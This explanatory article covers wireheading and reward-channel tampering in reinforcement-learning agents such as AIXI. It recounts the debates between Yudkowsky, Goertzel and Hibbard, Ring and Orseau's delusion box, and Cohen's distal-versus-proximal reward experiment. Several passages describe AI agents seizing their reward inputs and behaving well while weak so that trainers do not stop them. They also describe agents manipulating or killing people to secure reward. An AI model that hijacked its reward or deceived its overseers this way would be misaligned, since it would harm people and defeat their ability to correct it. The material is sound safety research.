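# Reward signals tied to sensory input as a failure mode for friendly AI

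## What is a reward channel, and how does AIXI use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, called an agent, learns how to act from a numerical score. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation of the result and a number, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, and it has to work out for itself which actions bring reward. A chess learner, for example, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, without being told whether any single move was good.

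The reward function is the rule or program that computes the reward from information about what happened. The reward channel is the part of the agent's input that carries the resulting number. For the chess learner, the function is the code that checks the board for mate, and the channel is the wire or variable that carries the result to the learner. As long as both work as intended, high reward goes with winning games, which is what the designers want. But once an agent that maximises the number is capable enough to affect the code or the wire, it has a reason to control the channel, whether or not it wins at chess.

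People first raised this worry in debates about friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Reward seems like a natural way to build one, by sending the agent a high number when people benefit and a low one when they suffer, and letting it learn the rest. Hutter (2012), the theory's founder, asked in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* whether pure reward maximisers would turn out to be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly, and listed the question among many that researchers had barely explored.

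### The rat and the wire

Taking over one's own reward is usually called wireheading, a term that comes from brain research by way of science fiction. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect, and the experimenters soon had rats switching on the current themselves. In a box with a pedal, a rat that got nothing for pressing it stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident because of where the pedal was, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered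 current, the rate was 200 or more an hour from the start. The review *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will pursue such stimulation over food and water.

Rewarding sensations usually come with things an animal needs, such as food, but an electrode in the brain can supply the reward alone. In Larry Niven's 1969 story now known as "Death by Ecstasy", people called wireheads have an electrical implant in the brain's pleasure centre and usually die from neglecting everything else. Writers on AI borrowed the word for a machine that raises its measured reward by controlling the signal or its measurement, without achieving what its designers meant the signal to track.

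The comparison is imperfect because Olds and Milner installed the electrode, and the rats learned what the pedal did by stepping on it. An agent that plans ahead using a model of its surroundings could in principle work out that such a pedal exists, or could be built, before ever experiencing its effect.

### Building AIXI

AIXI is such a planner, and the argument about reward channels was put into mathematical form using it. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in knowledge.

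*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts by modeling the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The two machines share two tapes. In cycle *k*, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a reply on the other, and the agent reads the reply. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

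In each cycle, the environment sends the agent a percept, which consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*. For a robot with AIXI as its brain, Hutter suggests that the observation would contain camera images and microphone signals, while the reward would combine the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with praise or punishment from a teacher. The separate reward channel began as a means of human control. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the environment the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

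AIXI keeps the full history of its actions and percepts, *a*₁*o*₁*r*₁*a*₂*o*₂*r*₂ and so on. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state of the environment contains everything relevant to what happens next, but AIXI does not. It may therefore treat two situations that look alike on camera differently if their pasts differ.

AIXI's hypotheses about what produces its percepts are computer programs. A program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so each program is a complete hypothesis about how the environment works, including how it determines reward. AIXI has to infer the reward function from experience, along with the rest of the environment, because it isn't given one. It starts with every possible program and discards each one as soon as its output disagrees with a percept AIXI receives. This approach also covers random environments, because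 a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

Discarding the programs that don't fit the history is not enough, because infinitely many still fit, however long the history is. One predicts that the sun will go on rising, another that it rises every day up to today and never again. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence and Occam's advice to favour the simplest. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability that fair coin flips would spell out exactly that program. Ray Solomonoff devised this simplicity prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents whose actions change what they see next.

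What remains is the choice of action. For each action now available, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, then the best action after each of those percepts, and so on to the end of its lifetime at cycle *m*. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter fits the whole agent on one line. With *x* as shorthand for a percept (the pair of *o* and *r* from one cycle), and 1:*m* for "cycles 1 to *m*", it reads:

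$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts *x*₁ to *x*ₘ when *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The result measures how plausible those percepts are, given those actions. The part of the sequence before cycle *k* has already happened, so a program that contradicts it contributes nothing. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the sequence. Each sum over an *x* averages over percepts that might arrive, and each "max" stands for AIXI making the best choice at a later cycle. The sums and maxes alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has learned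 by then. "Arg max" means that the formula returns the best action rather than its expected reward.

Later papers formulate this differently. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, writes the percept as a pair *e* = (*o*, *r*) and applies a discount factor, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, combine all the weighted programs into a single "mixture environment" and define AIXI as the best policy in it. In every version, AIXI maximises a sum of rewards received.

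### One decision, worked through

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, and that AIXI has one cycle left. It can take action A or action B.

| | Length | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second program | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight. Dividing both weights by their total turns them into probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. Action A then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and action B has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. AIXI picks A. (The formula above skips the division, which would scale the score of every action by the same factor and so leave the choice as it was.)

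If AIXI had more time, it could also use the reward as evidence. A reward of 1 after action A would rule out the second program, and a reward of 0 would rule out the first. Action B gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, so it would not help AIXI tell them apart.

That can change the decision. If the first program is one bit longer than the second, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With one cycle left, A has an expected reward of 0.33 and B has 0.5, so AIXI takes B. With three cycles left, it tries A first. If the first program is right, AIXI keeps choosing A and collects 3 in all. If the second is right, it gets nothing in the first cycle, switches to B and collects 1. The expected total is 1.67, against 1.5 for choosing B throughout. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity, because it explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up to get it.

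The program lengths in such an example depend on the programming language, that is, on the choice of *U*. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so theorists often set the choice aside. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, concede in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the choice may matter in practice. It could matter with programs as short as these, because a language that made the second program three bits shorter would reverse the first decision.

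### What the formula counts

The rest of the argument depends on two features of the formula. The first is that AIXI receives its reward as input, on the same tape as the camera image, and treats whatever computes the reward as part of the environment.

The second is that the formula scores only the history, past or projected. AIXI can model the outside world, and one of its programs might simulate a chessboard, an opponent and a room in detail. But that simulation stays on the simulated environment's private work tape, and the square bracket adds up only the rewards that come out on the shared tape. Suppose two programs both predict a reward of +1. In the first, the agent's moves win the game and the scoring code reports a win. In the second, the agent's actions have altered the scoring code, which reports a win while the board shows a loss. The bracket contains +1 in both cases, and no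 other term in the formula counts the lost game against the second course of action.

Hutter left such a term out deliberately. AIXI is general because its formula does not refer to chess, people, or anything else specific to a task. It can be applied to any task if someone can turn success into a number and send that number through the reward channel.

### An agent nobody can run

AIXI is uncomputable because evaluating the last sum in the formula requires knowing which of infinitely many programs print a given sequence of percepts. Some of them run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can identify which. A real computer could at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, and it could never tell that it had settled. Hutter also defined a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*.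 Its computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*, so a length limit of even 1,000 bits multiplies *t* by about 10³⁰¹. Rougher approximations do run, and Hutter describes one that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

A plan to make an AI friendly by rewarding it for good results could fail because the AI is too limited to earn the reward properly, or because it is very good at earning reward and reward is the wrong thing to maximise. These two causes are hard to separate in an existing system. Reasoning about AIXI is useful because it rules out the first. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights. So if AIXI would do something its designers would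 hate, more intelligence would not fix the problem. Kim and Lee likewise call AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AIs. Because its definition is complete, people who disagree about its behaviour can at least identify the step in the derivation that they disagree about.

The inference from AIXI to machines that people can build is much weaker. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice, and an actual system may not maximise reward in anything like AIXI's sense. AIXI also cannot represent itself as a machine that someone could damage or rewrite, because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable. But it can model the apparatus that computes and delivers its reward as well as it models anything else, because that apparatus is part of the environment.

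## Who objected to reward channels for friendly AI, and what is the claim?

Programs were inflating their own scores well before Hutter proposed AIXI. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented heuristics (rules of thumb for making discoveries) and gave each one a score called its Worth. One of the first, h59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat's team found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any ordinary safeguard. Lenat's solution was a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

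Yudkowsky (2001), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retold this story in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* under the heading "Wireheading 2" and called it the oldest problem in friendly AI. He expected Lenat's fix to work for a young AI but not forever, because an AI that improves itself will eventually have good reasons to revise the code that represents its goals. He proposed instead that the AI treat any change to its goal system as suspect, predict the consequences, and judge them by its current goals. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that some subgoal serves its main goal. Overwriting that figure with 100% would make it work harder on the subgoal, at the expense of everything else the main goal requires. An AI that looked far enough ahead would predict this and not make the change.

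This remedy works only if the main goal is something other than the score. Eurisko's purpose was to make discoveries, so a version that could foresee how h59 harmed that purpose would have had a reason to delete it. AIXI has ample foresight, but it evaluates the outcomes it predicts by their reward, so better foresight would only make it better at gaming the reward, as h59 did with its score.

### AIXI as an acid test

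In 2003 Yudkowsky brought up AIXI in an argument with Ben Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Goertzel, whose team was building an AI system called Novamente, expected an AI to learn morality largely from experience, with people giving it feedback on moral questions and reinforcing good behaviour. The programmers would learn what they needed to know along the way. Goertzel allowed that safety might turn out to require a systematic theory, but he expected to find that out by experimenting.

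Yudkowsky replied that the experiments might look fine until it was too late. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is enlightened self-interest and that AIs improve slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on him, cooperation is in its interest, so it cooperates, and he takes this as confirmation of his theory. Once it has surpassed him, it realizes that cooperation is no longer in its interest and that he doesn't know this. It offers to design a better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

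Yudkowsky called AIXI an "acid test" of people's intuitions, since anyone who trusts a method of moral training should be able to say what would happen if they used it on AIXI. Because AIXI is already fully defined, nobody can reply that the finished system won't have the flaw, as Goertzel could about his unfinished Novamente. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to suppose that his strategy would wipe out humanity when practised on AIXI, and that he hadn't noticed. He asked whether Goertzel would then count that as a "practice loss" and accept that he wasn't ready to build an AI smarter than people.

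Goertzel didn't take the test. He hadn't thought hard about AIXI, he was writing between other jobs, and he thought that what he missed about AIXI in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his team would miss in a system they knew far better. That is a reasonable defence of Novamente, but it doesn't show that the training method is safe. Yudkowsky's case had gaps as well. He admitted that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either, and that he hadn't published the theory behind his claim that AI morality could not come out right by accident. He also granted that nobody could formally prove that a particular project would end in disaster, because the outcome depends on the mistakes people tend to make.

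### The reward button and the counter

Yudkowsky (2004) discusses the reward channel in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which divides friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and finding a kind of goal that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species. He called the last one the hard part and gave two examples of goals that could fail this way. An AI whose fixed goal is a "reward button", which users press when the AI pleases them, may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers for its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

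Yudkowsky (2005) described the reward problem more exactly in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. He said that proving an AI is friendly would require an invariant, a property that provably survives every round of self-improvement. He then supposed that someone had built a physical, self-improving version of AIXI with the invariant "maximize reward channel", and pointed out two ways it could still go wrong.

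One failure is that the AI changes what "reward channel" refers to. Its designers meant a big green button attached to the machine, but the AI redirects the term to an internal counter that it can easily increase. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the designers' proof remains valid but is useless. This failure requires an agent that can alter its own workings, so it could affect a machine modeled on AIXI but not AIXI itself.

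Yudkowsky wrote that the other failure would occur even if everything worked exactly as Hutter specified. AIXI would reshape its whole future light cone, meaning everything its actions could ever affect, to make it as likely as possible that the reward channel stays at its maximum. It would give no weight to anything else, including human lives.

A better definition might prevent the first failure. An engineer could try to define "reward channel" so that the green button qualifies and no internal counter does. But this wouldn't help with the second failure, in which the AI already pursues the right channel and harms everyone else to secure it. The rest of the debate is mostly about this failure.

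### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument about the second failure goes like this:

1. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of rewards arriving on its input channel. (Mathematical: this is how Hutter defines it.)
2. The rewards come from physical things, such as a button, a wire and a person who presses the button, and an agent can affect these in ways its trainers did not intend. (Empirical.)
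3. With enough experience, AIXI will be able to predict what would happen if it did. (Empirical, because it depends on what AIXI gets to observe.)
4. At some point AIXI will expect more total reward from securing the channel against everyone, its trainers included, than from continuing to please them. (Empirical.)
5. So AIXI will secure the channel. (Mathematical: it follows from the steps above.)
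6. Securing the channel as firmly as possible will cost people their lives, or at least their control over the future. (Empirical.)
7. People want to live and to live well, and they don't want a high number on a channel in place of that. (About what people want.)

Therefore a sufficiently capable AIXI would not be friendly, even if its trainers had only ever rewarded good behaviour.

Almost nobody would dispute step 7, but it is essential to the argument because the other steps alone describe an agent that is doing its job extremely well. Steps 1 and 5 follow from Hutter's formula. Steps 4 and 6 are much less secure, since the formula doesn't specify how much reward the trainers give, how well they guard the button, or what it would take to keep them away from it permanently. In the 2005 message, Yudkowsky asserted both steps in one sentence without arguing for either.

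The conclusion also applies only to AIXI and to agents that choose in the same way. Someone who plans to train an AI with rewards can answer the argument by showing that the trained system would not choose its actions by their expected reward. Promising to reward it more wisely is not enough, because the argument already assumes that the trainers reward the right things. Replacing the reward with some other quantity computed from the input doesn't help either, since Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that reward is just one kind of sense data that an agent like AIXI could maximise.

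### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

Testing an agent and using it only if it behaves well is not a reliable safeguard, because an agent that maximises reward will behave well for as long as that is its best way of getting reward.

Suppose two agents choose actions by the same expected-reward formula and have been rewarded for the same things, but one is much more capable. Pleasing the trainers earns either agent 0.9 per cycle. An agent that tries to seize the reward channel gets 1 per cycle from then on if it succeeds. If it fails, the trainers switch it off and it gets nothing. Its expected reward per cycle from trying therefore equals its chance of success. The weak agent has a 1% chance, so it expects only 0.01 and goes on pleasing its trainers. With a 99% chance, the strong agent expects 0.99, which is more than 0.9, so it tries to seize the channel.

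Suppose the trainers begin by thinking it equally likely that the agent cares about people and that it cares only about reward. While its chance of success is below 90%, both hypotheses predict good behaviour with certainty, so the odds are still even after ten thousand good days. A clean record is evidence against a clumsy reward seeker, which might overrate its chances and make its move too early, but not against a careful one.

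Yudkowsky's later blog post *Magical Categories* made the same point about an AI that wants smiles. The AI would seem to work properly in its "childhood", when it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. One reader commented that this gets the motive slightly wrong. If the AI values every smile equally, the few it can get from its programmers count for almost nothing compared with the number it could manufacture later. Once it could see that far ahead, it would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from stopping it. The reader's version is worse for the trainers because the AI would have a reason to reassure them, for instance by claiming to have understood the moral point behind their rewards.

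### A failure of intelligence or of friendliness?

The most persistent defender of reward was Bill Hibbard, who worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In his 2001 proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more powerful machines, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and human unhappiness punished them, without anyone pressing a button.

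The argument began with Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), which was largely about politics. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to build the most powerful AIs and give them their own values, such as profit or military power, unless the public used the law to stop them. He thought Yudkowsky's guidelines would make this easier because they left words like "valid" and "mistaken" undefined. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky agreed that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". He worried less about conflicts of interest than about people whose definitions would turn out not to do what they expected.

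In his reply the next day, Hibbard (2003) argued that an AI's learning and reasoning only have to be accurate, and that safety should come from its basic values. He proposed that these values begin as simple measures of human happiness. The AI would elaborate them as it learned, much as a baby's liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into a complex attachment to its mother. Durant Schoon (2003), another subscriber, worried that an AI might follow such a value literally and send out nanomachines to drug everyone into bliss. Hibbard (2003) answered that drugs make people happy only in the short term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

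Yudkowsky then wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy Hibbard's reward, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In what he called a "silent kill", the design would seem to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight. Hibbard (2003) replied on 30 May that this described a crude stimulus-response loop with no intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would model what makes people happy over the long run, including family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would act on that model. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

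The example undermines Hibbard's argument. He cares about his wife, and he can tell from her voice that she is happy. An agent that values only the sound has no reason to prefer her to a recording, and the more accurate its model of the world, the more certain it will be that the recording produces the same sound. An accurate model lets an agent predict the results of its options, but doesn't determine which results it cares about. Hibbard partly agreed, since he insisted in the same debate that values can only come from other values, but he expected the value he had chosen to develop in the right direction.

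Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued again in June 2006, over a draft book chapter in which Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built that way might tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the AI would have to be smart enough to control the galaxy but not smart enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

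By then he had also changed his design. In a 2004 paper he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two learning processes. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to make them happy. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, asked Yudkowsky to criticise the new design and say whether he thought reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. If it was friendliness, Hibbard wanted a fair test case, with an AI that recognises emotions as well as any human and keeps relearning them as people change. The AI should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing unhappy people, and average happiness across people, so that it gains nothing just by changing their number.

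Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness, and that Hibbard was confusing two abilities. Any competent AI can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, because the images differ, but the images don't determine whether it puts them in the same class. He supported this with a calculation in *Magical Categories*. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each of them into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2 to the power of 2^65,536 possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so even a million labels would leave a vast number. Which of these the AI adopts depends on how it generalises, and its trainers may generalise differently.

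Yudkowsky (2006) had explained in an earlier message that more training will not necessarily fix this. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get a chance to mark one as wrong. Once the AI can make them, the trainers' frowns will count for very little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

In his last reply, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that an AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to agree with them. He added that if reinforcement learning couldn't produce a system able to learn this distinction, it couldn't produce a dangerous system either.

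Hibbard was right that an AI able to run the galaxy could predict what people would call a smile, and Yudkowsky never denied it. But the prediction helps only if it affects the reward. In the 2001 design it doesn't, because the engineers fix the recogniser before the AI becomes intelligent. In the 2004 design it does, as long as real people supply the agreement. Yudkowsky objected that the AI in the 2004 design could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". This brings back the reward channel, with human approval in place of the green button, and the AI could do it however well it understood the word "smile". He wrote in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect definition of a human smile would leave the AI free to wire a real face into a permanent smile and copy it.

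The smiley faces were a poor example because they let Hibbard answer that a smarter AI would classify better, whereas the argument about AIXI doesn't rely on bad classification. Yudkowsky had wanted to use AIXI in the chapter, but he thought it would take too much space to introduce, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it.

Hibbard later accepted a version of the argument. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Hutter's 2005 book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with describing that problem. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but now considered it moot. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists Yudkowsky's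 institute as one of his two affiliations.

His admission extends the argument to cases where people's satisfaction is the reward. The people are then part of the mechanism that produces the reward, so an AI can tamper with it by changing what satisfies them, without touching any hardware.

### Did Hutter agree?

In 2012 Yudkowsky claimed that Hutter, after some discussion with people from SIAI, had realised that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". When a reader who knew Hutter slightly wrote to ask him about this, Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

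The reader also asked Carl Shulman, who had made a similar claim about AIXI's "originators", for his source. Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation at a conference in which the person talking with Yudkowsky first pushed back and later agreed. But that person was Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, so the conversation was no evidence about Hutter.

Yudkowsky told the reader to publish the denial. He suggested that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had accepted, but allowed that his own memory might be wrong. He specifically remembered Hutter responding to the problem by inventing a variant of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. Such an agent would sit in its box pressing its button, provided it didn't expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. If Hutter did propose this, he must have taken the problem seriously, but he could have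 looked for a fix without conceding that the original design would kill people.

Hutter's published views fell in between. In his 2005 book, he warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers for reward, but he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its own reward feedback.

Hutter's later papers come much closer to Yudkowsky's claim. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, states that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, and wrote that reinforcement learning gives an agent a "dangerous incentive" to gain such power so that it can intervene in its own reward. By 2021 Hutter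 had therefore co-written papers that made most of Yudkowsky's argument, though they don't show what he said to Yudkowsky years earlier.

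## Why would an agent take control of its own reward input?

According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument about AIXI, it will learn how its reward channel works, and at some point it will expect more reward from securing the channel than from pleasing its trainers. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the second claim calculable. Their model has no trainers, buttons or wires. It keeps only the feature that makes tampering possible, the agent's ability to change its inputs before it receives them.

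### The delusion box

In Hutter's setup, whatever the environment writes on the shared tape reaches the agent unchanged. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers want the agent to deal with, and a delusion box. The box runs a program on each percept from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent.

The agent writes that program. Each of its actions therefore has two parts, an ordinary action *a* for the inner environment and a program *d* for the box. If the inner environment responds with the percept *x*, the agent receives *d*(*x*). At first the program copies its input, so an agent that leaves the box alone sees the inner environment as it is. A chess learner could instead send a program that sets every reward to the maximum and leaves the picture of the board alone, so that it would receive the maximum reward even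 when it could see that it was losing.

Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. They made this shortcut easy by designing a box that always works and carries no penalty for use. The inner environment also cannot read the box's program, so a trainer there could not look up what the agent had done.

Ring and Orseau then asked what four agents would do with a box. All four choose actions with a formula like AIXI's, but one seeks reward, one pursues a goal, one tries to predict correctly, and one seeks knowledge. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" because not all of their work meets the standard of theorem and proof.

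### When the reward seeker uses the box

Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to a box existing. Let r̄ be the average reward per cycle that the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent tries to program the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. If the box exists, it gets 1 per cycle. If not, the attempt earns at least 0. Its expected reward per cycle is therefore at least *P*. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so it expects at most *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*). Trying the box is certainly better once

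$$P > P\bar{r} + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that gets no reward for honest behaviour will use the box by the time it is 50% sure that the box exists. If honest behaviour yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle, the threshold is 67%, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Trainers can delay the switch by giving high rewards, but unless they give the maximum in every cycle, the agent will still switch once it has enough evidence that the box exists.

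These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation favours honesty in two ways. It assumes that honest behaviour would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box, even if it earns only 0.5 in a world with one, and that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets no reward. If honest behaviour instead earns r̄ in both worlds, the agent tries the box when *P* exceeds r̄, and the thresholds fall from 50%, 67% and 91% to 0%, 50% and 90%. If the agent also loses no reward from a failed attempt, any probability above zero is enough for it to try.

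The argument's weak point is its assumption about *P*. The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for *P* to be as high as they need. Their first statement therefore describes what a reward seeker does once it believes in the box. They add that a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, would use the box too. Requiring a proof that an action earns more reward doesn't prevent this if the reward itself is faulty.

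### Do other goals avoid the box?

The goal seeker gets a value of 1, once, when its inputs show that it has achieved its goal. The value halves with every cycle of delay. Suppose a sequence of 3 inputs is enough to show success, and really achieving the goal takes 10 actions. Faking success is then worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists, and achieving the goal is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. If *P* is the probability the agent gives to the box existing, it uses the box when *P* × 1/8 is more than 1/1024, or when *P* is above 2⁻⁷, about 0.8%.

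That figure is low mainly because this agent discounts delayed rewards so steeply. If each cycle of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold in the same example would be 0.99⁷, or about 93%. But a fake can never take longer than the real thing, since the real thing also has to produce a convincing sequence of inputs. So whenever the fake is quicker, an agent with enough confidence in the box will choose the fake.

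Ring and Orseau's "goal seeker" has an observation-based utility, like the reward seeker. Its goal is a function of its inputs alone, so it doesn't care about the world, although its name could suggest that it does.

The prediction seeker gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. It can make prediction trivial by programming the box to produce a sequence such as all zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that it will learn that there is a box long before it understands the world behind it. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, so the agent needs more mistakes to find the truth if the truth seemed less probable at first. If the environments with a box have a combined starting weight of 1/1024, about 10 mistakes are enough to establish that there is one. The exact environment might start with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and take about 1,000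 mistakes to identify. After the first few mistakes, the agent can use the box to shut out the real inputs and avoid any further mistakes.

Only the knowledge seeker resists the delusion box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some distant cycle. When it writes its own inputs, every hypothesis that includes a box predicts them correctly, so it needs real inputs from the inner environment to rule any of these out. Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal knowledge seeker, which already knows how its environment will respond, "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it might still use the box occasionally. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't prove it.

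Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it is a strange candidate for a friendly AI, because people matter to it only as something to learn about. Some knowledge seekers also get distracted. In *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University, Aslanides (2016) ran small versions of several such agents. Two of them, which like Ring and Orseau's agent seek inputs they find hard to predict, fixated on a source of random noise and did not explore. A third, which measures how much an input changes its beliefs, explored normally.

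Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a drug user, except that it can still observe its environment and reason as well as before, because it only has to overwrite a number. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the rest of their inputs, which blinds them to their environment. This difference matters when the agent has something to lose, as it does later in the same paper, where the environment can delete its code.

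### Learning that the signal is what pays

An agent could believe that its reward comes from the signal itself rather than from the results the signal reports. Trainers are unlikely to teach an agent this on purpose, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent would have good reason to find out for itself whether it is true.

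Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, with a screen that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The screen is always right, so nobody has to define what is good. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

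The agent now has to work out where its reward comes from. It could use what Cohen calls the distal (far from the agent) model, in which the reward is the number on the screen, or a proximal (close to the agent) model, in which the reward is the number the camera records. Both models fit everything the agent has observed, as long as nothing has come between the camera and the screen. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which the reward is whatever number travels down the wire from the camera.

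The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the screen (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model) by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the screen shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so it drops the distal model. It can then expect more reward from controlling what the camera sees than from improving the world.

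The agent aims throughout to maximise the reward it receives, and it only learns a better way to do so from the experiment. Cohen thinks earlier discussions overlooked this by assuming a reinforcement learner would consider only the proximal model. His agent can start out almost certain that its reward comes from doing good, and behave accordingly, until it runs the experiment.

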